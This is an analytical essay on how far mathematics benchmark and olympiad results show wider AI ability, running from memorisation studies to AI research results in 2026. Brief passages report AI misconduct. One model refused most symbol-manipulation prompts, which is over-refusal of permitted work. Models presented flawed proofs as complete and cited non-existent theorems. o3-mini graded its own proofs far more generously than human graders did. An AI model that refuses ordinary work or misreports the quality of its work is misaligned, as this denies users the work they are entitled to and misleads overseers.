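With all the additions included, scores fell about as much as in 2024. On the 117 questions whose additions GPT-5.5 classified as clearly irrelevant, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, and no drop was statistically significant. The filter may have kept only the easiest cases, and Claude and GPT-5.5 often differed on which additions were ambiguous. The GPT-4o result is the most interesting because the test used the August 2024 version, so progress since then can't explain it. If clearly irrelevant facts don't lower that model's score either, ambiguous questions probably caused much of the original drop. The kiwi answer was still a mistake, because the smaller kiwis still count toward the total.

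#### Changing the method as well as the numbers

A model that has memorised a method will still solve a problem when only its numbers change. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses two altered versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH. The original method still works on one version but fails on the other because of a small change to the problem.

For example, an original problem asks for the chance that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table were sitting next to each other, which is 1/12. In the altered version, the three give talks in a random order, and the second speaker must have been sitting next to both the first and the third. The second speaker must therefore be the middle one of the three, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so the answer is a third of 1/12, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it right in 10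 of 20 attempts. In some of the other attempts, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

| Model | Original problems | Same method works | New method needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
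| MetaMath 13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

MetaMath is the clearest case of memorisation. It solved 32% of the original problems from MATH's published training set, but only 5% of those from the test set. It solved 7% of the training problems after their numbers or other details had changed.

The drops in the last column are harder to interpret because, as Huang and colleagues accept, the problems that need a new method are also more difficult. To separate the two causes, they read 20 of o1-mini's wrong answers to problems where it could solve an easier version. They attributed 40% of these errors to memorised methods, though with only 20 cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%. A share of 40% would account for about half of the 16 points the model lost.

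#### Newer models

The scores of the strongest models of 2025 and 2026 fall much less when the altered problems are about as hard as the originals. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) tests models on reworded problems. GPT-5 fell from 97.7% to 96.9%, while one of the smallest models lost almost 10 points. *RIDE* (2025) tests models on problems that a language model rewrote to be harder. GPT-5 solved 28 of the 30 original AIME problems from 2024 and 26 of the rewritten ones, a difference that could easily be chance. It solved all 40 problems from another contest in both versions. These results may make GPT-5 look slightly better than it is, because the researchers used it to filter out faulty questions.

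Stranger changes have larger effects. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tests 13 ways of disguising a problem's text. GPT-5.4's scores fell by 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Gemini scored 99% on AIME problems when the text snaked horizontally across the page, but 65% when it snaked vertically. A low score there is weak evidence about mathematical ability, because reading such a page is a puzzle in itself. Claude Opus 4.6's scores fell by 52%, mainly because it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, so a score can evidently also fall without any loss of ability.

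A high score on a standard test doesn't guarantee a good result on a modified one. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reports a test in which models predict what short computer programs will do. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 99% with the benchmark's original inputs. When the researchers changed the inputs, GPT-5.2's score fell by 19.5 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's did not fall.

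### Right answers without a valid argument

The AIME gives no marks for reasoning, so a model can earn full marks by spotting a pattern in a few small cases and guessing that it continues. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that do well on such tests can also write proofs. It used the 2025 USAMO, the US olympiad for which the AIME is a qualifying round. The six problems are worth 7 points each. The researchers tested the first models within hours of the problems' release, with four attempts at each problem. Two experienced competitors marked every proof, using a scheme based on the human contest.

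The best of 11 models, a version of DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025, scored 12.6 points out of 42. Among the models available before the contest, only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 5%, with 10.3 points. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.9.

The models' arithmetic and algebra were mostly good. Their proofs failed because of faulty logic, unproved assumptions or a plan that could not work, and o3-mini often skipped an essential step by calling it trivial. Gemini cited theorems that don't exist. Students usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always presented their proofs as complete.

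Some errors seemed to come from training that rewards a final answer in a box. In one case, the model QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfied the conditions, but then gave only 2 as its final answer.

AI graders would have hidden the problem. When o3-mini graded the same proofs with access to the marking scheme and a correct solution, it gave its own proofs 19.5 points, compared with 0.9 from human graders, and QwQ's proofs 23.8 points, compared with 1.2.

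This doesn't show that the models reached their AIME answers by bad reasoning, because the USAMO is much harder and most students who do well on the AIME would also struggle with it. GPT-5 scored 95% on the 2025 AIME, 65.6% on the short-answer olympiad problems in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), and 38% on the 2025 IMO proofs. The comparison is rough because the three sets of problems differ in other ways, but it suggests that the harder mathematics and the need for a proof each caused about half of the fall from 95% to 38%.

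#### How quickly proofs improved

Petrov and colleagues suggested that the kind of reinforcement learning used for DeepSeek-R1 might not be enough for rigorous proofs. But proof scores rose within four months. In July 2025, xAI reported that its Grok 4 Heavy system had scored 62% on the same USAMO. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* treats that figure with caution because xAI marked the proofs itself. The reviewer found a mistake in the system's solution to one of the two hardest problems and thought its solution to the other was even weaker.

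OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's gold-medal systems each scored 35 points at the IMO in the same month, while GPT-5 scored 16 on the same exam in Balunovic and colleagues' test, three points short of a bronze medal. GPT-5 reached that score by writing 32 proofs for each problem and choosing the best through a series of head-to-head comparisons. One judge who looked at a sample of the models' unfiltered proofs estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without this selection step.

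Much of the difference may come from how people use the models. Lin Yang, a UCLA professor, reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public model, scored 35 points on this paper with special prompts and several rounds of work. The same model scored 13.3 when Balunovic and colleagues tested it. High scores were also easier to reach on this paper, whose first five problems human experts rated as unusually easy for an IMO.

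Later results, such as AxiomProver's computer-checked proofs for the 2025 Putnam, are harder to doubt. "Proof or Bluff?" fairly described public models in the spring of 2025, but a forecaster who used it to predict slow progress on proofs would have been wrong by the summer.

#### Valid solutions that bypass the insight

A correct solution may not show the ability the examiner meant to test. One problem in the 2025 AIME is to find where the parabola y = x² − 4 meets a copy of itself rotated by 60°. A clever student notices that the rotation has the same effect here as a reflection, and only has to find where the parabola meets a straight line. Epoch AI found that language models instead write out the equation of the rotated curve, combine it with the original and solve a fourth-degree equation.

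Solving a problem by long calculation is good mathematics, and more dependable than waiting for an insight. But contestants rarely have time for it, so a high score is evidence of a student's ingenuity but not necessarily of a model's.

#### Twenty problems from a sceptic

For *A set of 20 handcrafted problems* (2025), Ernest Davis wrote new questions to avoid both contamination and familiar wording. He meant them to be slightly unusual but within reach of a good mathematics student, and tested three versions of ChatGPT on them. The best, o4-mini-high with web search, scored about 83%. Without web search it scored 65%, and o3 scored between 68% and 78%, depending on how much partial credit it deserved.

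Most of the mistakes were ones a person might make. None of the versions distinguished between a satellite being directly above a place at 40° north and crossing the plane that contains the circle of latitude at 40° north. Two left out the negative solutions to an equation, although the question had given an example with a negative number. But all three used a theorem Davis did not know to find a much simpler proof of one result than the one Davis had found after three hours of work.

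Davis, a self-described "notorious AI-skeptic", concluded that it would now take a lot of work to collect many problems of this kind that the best version gets wrong. With only twenty problems, the 83% score is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 62% to 94%. Davis also had no human results for comparison, only a guess that a capable student with mathematical software would get 80% to 90%. The result is still strong evidence, because the person who chose the problems was trying to make the models fail.

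### The dispute over FrontierMath

Keeping a benchmark's problems secret is meant to prevent contamination, but an AI developer that funds the benchmark may still have access to them. OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's funding. Critics suspected that OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark. Epoch AI replied that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to do so, and that Epoch AI would withhold the solutions to 50 problems as a check.

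Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. But access can raise a score without any training on the problems, because a company that can mark its own attempts can pick the version, prompt or amount of computing that works best. Epoch AI's own result for o3, closer to 18.7%, would be expected if OpenAI had done this, but also if it had just used more computing or a different set of problems.

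The 50 withheld solutions are a weak safeguard. For a score near 25%, the standard error on 50 problems is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 0.06,

so an advantage of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. Balunovic and colleagues object to private benchmarks more generally, because the owner can give some organisations access and outsiders can't verify the results.

### What the defences can't rule out

New exams are the best protection against contamination, but they are short. Balunovic and colleagues combined four contests for a total of 130 problems and had each model answer every problem four times, which gave GPT-5 an average of 91.3% with a margin of 2.4 points. That margin is calculated as if the four answers to a problem were independent, although a model that fails a problem once will probably fail it again. If the four answers always agreed, the margin would be twice as wide. Few contests are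 hard enough to be useful. The researchers left out the Kangaroo contest because models already did too well on it, and they expected that contests with short answers might stop separating the best models as early as 2026.

Held-out problems can form a larger test, but they are expensive and don't stay secret forever. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark covering dozens of subjects that keeps only some of its questions private, needed a $500,000 prize fund to attract questions. Testing a company's model on secret problems normally means sending them to the company. Zhang and colleagues thought companies were unlikely to train on GSM1k after such tests, but they kept some extra problems back in case GSM1k leaked. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, after which it would be no safer than GSM8K.

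Altered questions are easy to produce in large numbers, but a model that has memorised the method will still pass if the changes are small. Larger changes usually make the problems harder, so it is difficult to know how much of a lower score is due to memorisation.

Marking proofs reveals bad reasoning, but a model can also memorise a good proof, so the problems have to be new. Expert markers are slow and expensive, and may be more generous if they know whose work they are marking. A proof checker like Lean avoids that bias, but somebody still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

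If many systems take the test and only the best result counts, the top scorer may just have been lucky, and none of these methods prevents that. Reaching a milestone would be better evidence of ability if the resolution conditions required the winning system to pass a second new exam without being changed. Independent experts would also need to mark its work without knowing who produced it. Epoch AI observed in 2025 that no AI company had used this kind of marking when it reported its own proof scores.

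## What a passed exam says about wider ability

Lagerros and Goldhaber's question mattered because passing an unseen exam with sound reasoning might be evidence that a system has wider ability. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on how likely a system without wider ability would be to pass.

### Bayes' rule applied to a pass

In the Future of Humanity Institute's research agenda, Dafoe asked for milestones that AI would reach if, and only if, an important event were near. Suppose that before an exam, a forecaster sees a 10% chance that AI is close to the general abilities of an educated adult, and thinks an AI that close would pass 95% of the time. In 1,000 such cases, AI would be that close in 100 and would pass in 95 of those. How much a pass should change the forecaster's estimate depends on how often AI would pass in the other 900.

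If AI would pass half the time anyway, there are 450 misleading passes, and

P(E | Y) = 95 / (95 + 450) ≈ 17%.

If it would pass only 5% of the time, there are 45, and

P(E | Y) = 95 / (95 + 45) ≈ 68%.

A pass is weak evidence in one case and strong evidence in the other, but a failure is informative in both. It lowers the chance of E from 10% to about 1%, because an AI close to general ability would almost certainly have passed, at least if somebody had tested it.

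Nobody can measure the crucial number directly, because history happens only once. Gaming the benchmark raises it, and Dafoe added that a milestone may become a symbol that attracts research for its own sake. An Olympiad gold medal is one such symbol.

Dafoe also wanted milestones to be informative as a set, which they won't be if they depend heavily on one another. Suppose AI passes five exams, each of which it would have passed half the time anyway. If the five results were independent, they would raise the chance of E from 10% to 73%. If one improvement in language models produced all five, the first would raise it to 17% and the other four would add nothing.

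### What exams measure in people and in machines

The argument for reading exam results narrowly predates language models. Early AI researchers such as Allen Newell studied chess because people use reasoning, search, perception and memory to play it, and they assumed that a program would need the same general abilities. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet replied that chess involves these abilities in humans, but engineers who want only a chess program can take shortcuts and build one that does nothing else. The general ability is in the engineers, who could go on to solve a different problem. Chollet extended the argument to programs that learn, because more training data can improve a program's skill at a task without helping it with anything unfamiliar.

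The way examiners choose questions gives another reason for caution. Communications of the ACM describes how they try out questions on students and discard any that fail to separate stronger students from weaker ones. Exams therefore leave out questions that every candidate can answer, so they don't test the abilities that all candidates share. Employers and universities take those abilities for granted when they read a person's result, but they can't do so with a machine's.

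In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses three smiles to show that similar behavior can have different causes. A baby's smile probably means happiness, a similar expression on a monkey means terror, and on a robot it is the output of a program. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell writes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in current AI, which can do very well on one problem and fail on another like it. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, has also said that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

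The argument that a passed exam indicates wider ability starts from the kind of AI that passed. DeepMind's 2019 network could do only mathematics, and AiFu could do only SAT questions. GPT-4 was a general-purpose model, and OpenAI reported high scores for it on SAT mathematics, the bar exam, and several other school and university tests. A shortcut that works for one exam is unlikely to work for twenty very different ones, so a system that passes all of them probably draws on some ability that the exams share.

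Chollet's point about training data weakens this argument but doesn't defeat it. A company could in principle train a model on material for every exam separately. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls this the "contingent" explanation for broad success and contrasts it with a "deep" one, in which a single underlying ability improves and every score rises with it.

### The common factor

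If scores on different kinds of tests rise and fall together, they can be summarised with one number per model. Factor analysis and the closely related method of principal components find the weighted average of the scores that explains the most variation between models. For ten unrelated tests, the best such average would explain little more than a tenth of the variation.

In people, one factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in cognitive test scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 AI models on 10 benchmarks. Epoch AI found that one factor accounts for about half the variation in a more varied collection of benchmarks, where a mock AIME had nearly the same weight as tests of programming, common-sense trick questions and video games.

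A model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on another almost as well even when the benchmarks are of different types. When Epoch AI compared the rankings of the same models on pairs of benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

Much of this agreement could simply reflect time, since a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at nearly everything. Spelling and arithmetic scores would likewise correlate strongly among children aged 5 to 18, because the older ones are better at both. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) tried to remove this effect from the scores of 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for it reduced that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to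 59.6%, so most of the share remained. The size of the drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval that includes zero.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the common factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation in scores among models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64% among models from late 2024 onwards, when companies began to release reasoning models. But the later figure comes from only four models, and with so few, it can't fall below 33% whatever the scores are. Models were also scoring close to the maximum on some of the benchmarks by then, which left little variation for any factor to explain.

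Anthropic's Claude models are good at long computer tasks but weaker at mathematics and images. This uneven profile supports the contingent explanation, because it suggests that models improve more in the areas their developers work on. In Epoch AI's data, the five models that fitted the profile best were all Anthropic's, and the five furthest in the opposite direction were all OpenAI's. The difference persisted in September 2026, when Epoch AI rated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra highest in mathematics, at 170, but gave it 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

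The deep and contingent explanations lead to the same forecast as long as companies try to improve everything at once, because a new record in mathematics then usually comes with gains elsewhere. They lead to different forecasts for a system like AxiomProver, which its developers built for proofs. If the contingent explanation is right, AxiomProver's Putnam result is no evidence of ability in law or medicine. A milestone is therefore better evidence of wider ability if the rules require a general-purpose model.

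This does not contradict Mitchell, because a common factor describes average scores over hundreds of questions. Two averages can rise together while a model still fails some questions that a child could answer.

### What an Olympiad medal could show

Mathematics offers the best test of how far exam success extends, because its problems range continuously from those in school exams to those still unsolved. Just before the 2025 IMO, an Epoch AI analyst set out what different results would mean. The analyst thought a medal was a poor measure, because the score needed for gold depends on how hard the human contestants find the problems, and different problems are hard for AI.

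In 2024, for example, DeepMind's AlphaProof solved a problem that defeated almost all the contestants. People solve it by proving general facts about the function, whereas AlphaProof applied the given condition repeatedly until it had worked through a long list of cases. It failed on two combinatorics problems that could not be solved this way and needed a new idea. The analyst therefore considered a creative solution more important than any medal.

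In the essay, the analyst also forecast a 60% chance that a language model would solve at least three problems, and only a 5% chance that one would either find a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6, which are usually the hardest. The systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both solved problem 3, which met the literal terms of the 5% forecast.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains why two AI systems' success at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad meant less than it seemed to. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems on a scale where the hardest score about 50. The five problems that AI solved in 2025 were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25 (problem 3). Earlier systems had already solved harder problems, with AlphaProof solving one rated 40 in 2024 and a Google language model solving one rated 30 in May 2025. The remaining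 2025 olympiad problem was rated 50, and neither system found even the right answer.

The solutions didn't look creative either. Problem 1 becomes easy once you see that removing one line from a triangular arrangement leaves a smaller arrangement of the same kind. Chen's solution makes this step in a sentence, while the AI systems needed paragraphs of algebra. The analyst concluded that the real advance was reliability, since each system submitted one proof per problem and made no logical errors in five of those proofs.

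This account convincingly shows how little one contest could reveal. AI had a good chance of winning gold on that exam paper without any new ability, so by Bayes' rule the medal was weak evidence of one. But a reader who took the medal as a sign that AI would soon do original mathematics would have been right, while many experts who looked more closely were wrong.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said in a January 2026 interview with Epoch AI that AI had by then settled a few open problems, but that these were about as hard as an easy or middling IMO problem. He said models were strong at inequalities and at searches where they could write code. In algebraic geometry, they mostly looked for a similar result in the literature and added a step or two. He had never received a promising idea from a model for a deep open problem.

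Litt saw several differences between contests and research. Contest problems require a limited set of known techniques, and contestants have hours to solve them. Research can take months, during which a mathematician plays with a new object until its behaviour becomes familiar. Models could not do six-month tasks or get to know a new object this way. Mathematicians also create definitions, conjectures and theories, and Litt had seen no sign of these from AI.

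From this, Litt gave a 25% chance that by early 2030 AI would regularly and autonomously produce papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, for about $100,000 each. Litt also gave a 15% chance that anyone would prove the Riemann hypothesis within ten years, and did not expect AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem by itself in that time. Ten months later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it, but because a mathematician was involved, the proof doesn't clearly count as AI solving the problem by itself.

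### First Proof

That year, a project called First Proof tested whether AI could move from contest problems to research problems. The mathematicians who organised it collected problems that had come up in research and that somebody had solved but not published, so each had an answer that an AI could not have seen.

The first round, in February, was an informal experiment. Anyone could try the ten problems for a week, and nobody checked how much help the AI systems had received. OpenAI (2026) published attempts at all ten and judged that at least five were probably correct. It had at first thought its proof for problem 2 was probably correct too, but changed its mind after experts found the proof wrong.

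The next round was much stricter. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems themselves, with one attempt per problem, a limit of 24 hours and no human help. Two or three specialists refereed each solution as if for a journal, without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it needed no more than minor corrections. According to Nature, this was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from training data and formal marking by mathematicians.

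| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof allowed | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the AI systems | Participants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Marking | Informal discussion | Expert referees | Expert referees, with negative scores for errors |
| OpenAI's result | At least 5 of 10, by its own estimate | 4 or 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Best result in the formal tests | None | 6 or 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
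| Problems solved by at least one system | No formal count | 7 | 10 |

ProofCouncil, built by an academic team, scored highest in both formal tests. It is a harness, meaning software that calls AI models many times and has them check one another's work. First Proof (2026) puts ProofCouncil's cost in October at $1,888 for the ten problems, compared with $36 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra alone.

Two more correct answers out of ten could easily be chance, and the problems were different each time. Still, the scores rose while the organisers allowed longer proofs, and the costs fell, so there was probably real progress between June and October.

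The scores do not measure how much of a mathematician's work AI can do. For the June round, the organisers first tried the problems on several public models for up to 30 minutes and kept ten, none of which those models had solved. This made the test harder than a random sample of research problems, though the page limit made it easier, since many important proofs are far longer. Abouzaid and colleagues also could not test whether AI can propose interesting conjectures or useful definitions, which they consider at least as important as proofs.

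The referees' comments fit Litt's description of uneven ability. AI did best on problems that resembled published results. Three systems solved one problem by adapting the problem author's earlier paper, and several solutions borrowed its wording without citing it. Many solutions covered the routine steps in great detail and skipped the hardest one. But one system solved a probability problem with a new approach that impressed the referees, while none made substantial progress on a metric geometry problem.

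#### Equal exam scores, unequal research

The October round also showed that general benchmarks can be poor predictors of research ability. In May, Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones on general benchmarks. First Proof tested a system built on one of them, Kimi K3. It cost about $2,000 to run, and every solution it submitted contained major errors. Referees thought it generally weaker than the best OpenAI model of December 2025, ten months earlier. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists its score as 0 out of 10, against 3 to 9 for the other four systems. The result concerns only one open-weight system, however, and a better harness might have helped.

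*TCSAlgBench* (2026) tests whether models can prove research-level theorems in theoretical computer science. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 100% on the 2026 AIME, but over five runs of this test, GPT-5.5 proved 18.1% of the theorems and Claude Opus 4.8 proved 4.5%. Their AIME scores did not reflect the large gap between the exam and research, or the fourfold difference between the models. Once every leading model passes an exam, a pass is no longer evidence of an ability that only some of them have.

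### From known answers to open problems

OpenAI had learned to be careful about claiming to have solved open problems. In October 2025, its vice president of science announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found existing solutions in the literature, which was useful but far less remarkable.

In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten other problems. It said mathematicians had made no progress on the main result of each for at least a decade. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the solutions came with proofs in Lean. Willison (2026) notes that each solution cost under $2,000, but that OpenAI did not report how many problems it had tried without success.

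OpenAI's October release supplied that missing number. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the company gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. By OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. The success rate for full solutions was therefore

0.63 × 372 / 4,000 ≈ 6%.

No mathematician had answered these questions, so a score of 6% on them is not comparable to a failing 6% on an exam. About 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs. OpenAI withdrew three papers and corrected 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

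The most striking paper concerns the zeta function, whose zeros control how the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis places all the important zeros on the line where the real part is 1/2. Mathematicians had been able to rule out zeros only in a sliver at the edge of the region around that line, and the sliver narrows to nothing. Then, a month before the full hypothesis was proved, OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and the result has a Lean proof. The paper's stated contribution is making two existing methods work together. This fits Litt's suggestion that a new technique may be only a combination of many old ones, and it makes it harder to separate applying mathematics from inventing it.

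Leech and colleagues rate at least three of the results as worthy of a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, and estimate that a typical result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. On that evidence, AI probably reached Litt's *Annals* standard in about nine months. Litt was right that AI was uneven and that contests differ from research, but wrong about how long these differences would hold AI back.

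#### How long research took to follow exams

The table counts months from GPT-4's SAT result, the first clear pass on a school exam.

| What AI did | Date | Months after the school exam |
|---|---|---|
| Passed a school mathematics exam | March 2023 | 0 |
| Reached a gold-medal score at the IMO | July 2025 | 28 |
| Solved all 12 Putnam problems | December 2025 | 33 |
| Proved several unpublished research results | February 2026 | 35 |
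| Solved ten problems that had been stuck for a decade | August 2026 | 41 |
| Published results on 372 open problems | October 2026 | 43 |

General-purpose models did succeed at exams before they produced important research, which came about three and a half years after the school exam and about one year after the Olympiad gold. A forecaster in 2023 who took the SAT score as a sign that original mathematics was less than five years away would have been right, though few people drew that conclusion.

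Computers in general do not need to do well in exams before they can contribute to mathematical research. Mathematicians used one to check the cases in the proof of the four colour theorem in the 1970s, and in 1988 Noam Elkies used a computer search to disprove a conjecture of Euler's about sums of fourth powers. Those machines could not have read an exam paper. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also improved on some known research results before any AI won Olympiad gold, but only on problems where a program could score each attempt. Exam results are therefore a poor early sign of research ability in specialised tools, though they are useful for systems that work through problems somewhat as people do.

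Even for language models, one sequence of events isn't enough to reliably estimate the interval between passing the exams and achieving the later results. Longer reasoning, reinforcement learning and more computing power improved both the exam scores and the later results. The exams did not cause those results, and the interval depended on how quickly companies added these improvements. It might be much longer in a field without easy, reliable checks like Lean's.

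### Outside mathematics

In May 2026, Epoch AI argued that designers of new reasoning benchmarks will have to give up at least one of four things: text-only questions, short tasks, easy marking, or questions on which human experts still beat AI. School exams have short, easily marked questions. Much paid work involves long tasks with no answer key, so AI's performance on it may improve at a different speed.

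Zhu's analysis includes four benchmarks meant to resemble work. One consists of professional tasks, one of command-line tasks, and two of conversations in which an AI must use tools to help a customer. Zhu predicted each model's score on one of these from its scores on the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of the 11 accounted for 77% of the variation, and a version with three factors for 81%. A buyer who knew only a model's general score would therefore have a good idea of how it ranks on the work-like tests.

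This is weaker evidence about exams than it sounds, because the 11 benchmarks used for each prediction always included the other three work-like ones. Zhu did not predict all four from academic tests alone. More importantly, the four are still benchmarks, and Zhu did not compare any score with how well a model performs in an actual job. This gap is common. In a review of 445 benchmarks that Zhu cites, only 53% offered any evidence that they measure what they are supposed to measure.

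In the AI Digest's survey for 2025, the same people predicted both benchmark scores and wider effects. Their median benchmark forecasts were mostly close to the actual scores. Epoch AI describes their record on wider effects as mixed. Some of the questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its official assessment of the dangers from its own models.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
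|---|---|---|
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level to medium | 60% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its risk level for model autonomy to medium | 65% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its risk level for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to high | 30% | Yes |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

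Many participants had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with weapons. By contrast, people in AI overestimated how worried the public would be.

Revenue is the most useful comparison, because it measures what customers will pay for. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when revenue had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion, so most of the error remains.

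The revenue figures, at least for 2025, are evidence against the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's claim that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict but useful only as fast as sceptics predict. They also show that we can infer little about the economy from a benchmark forecast.
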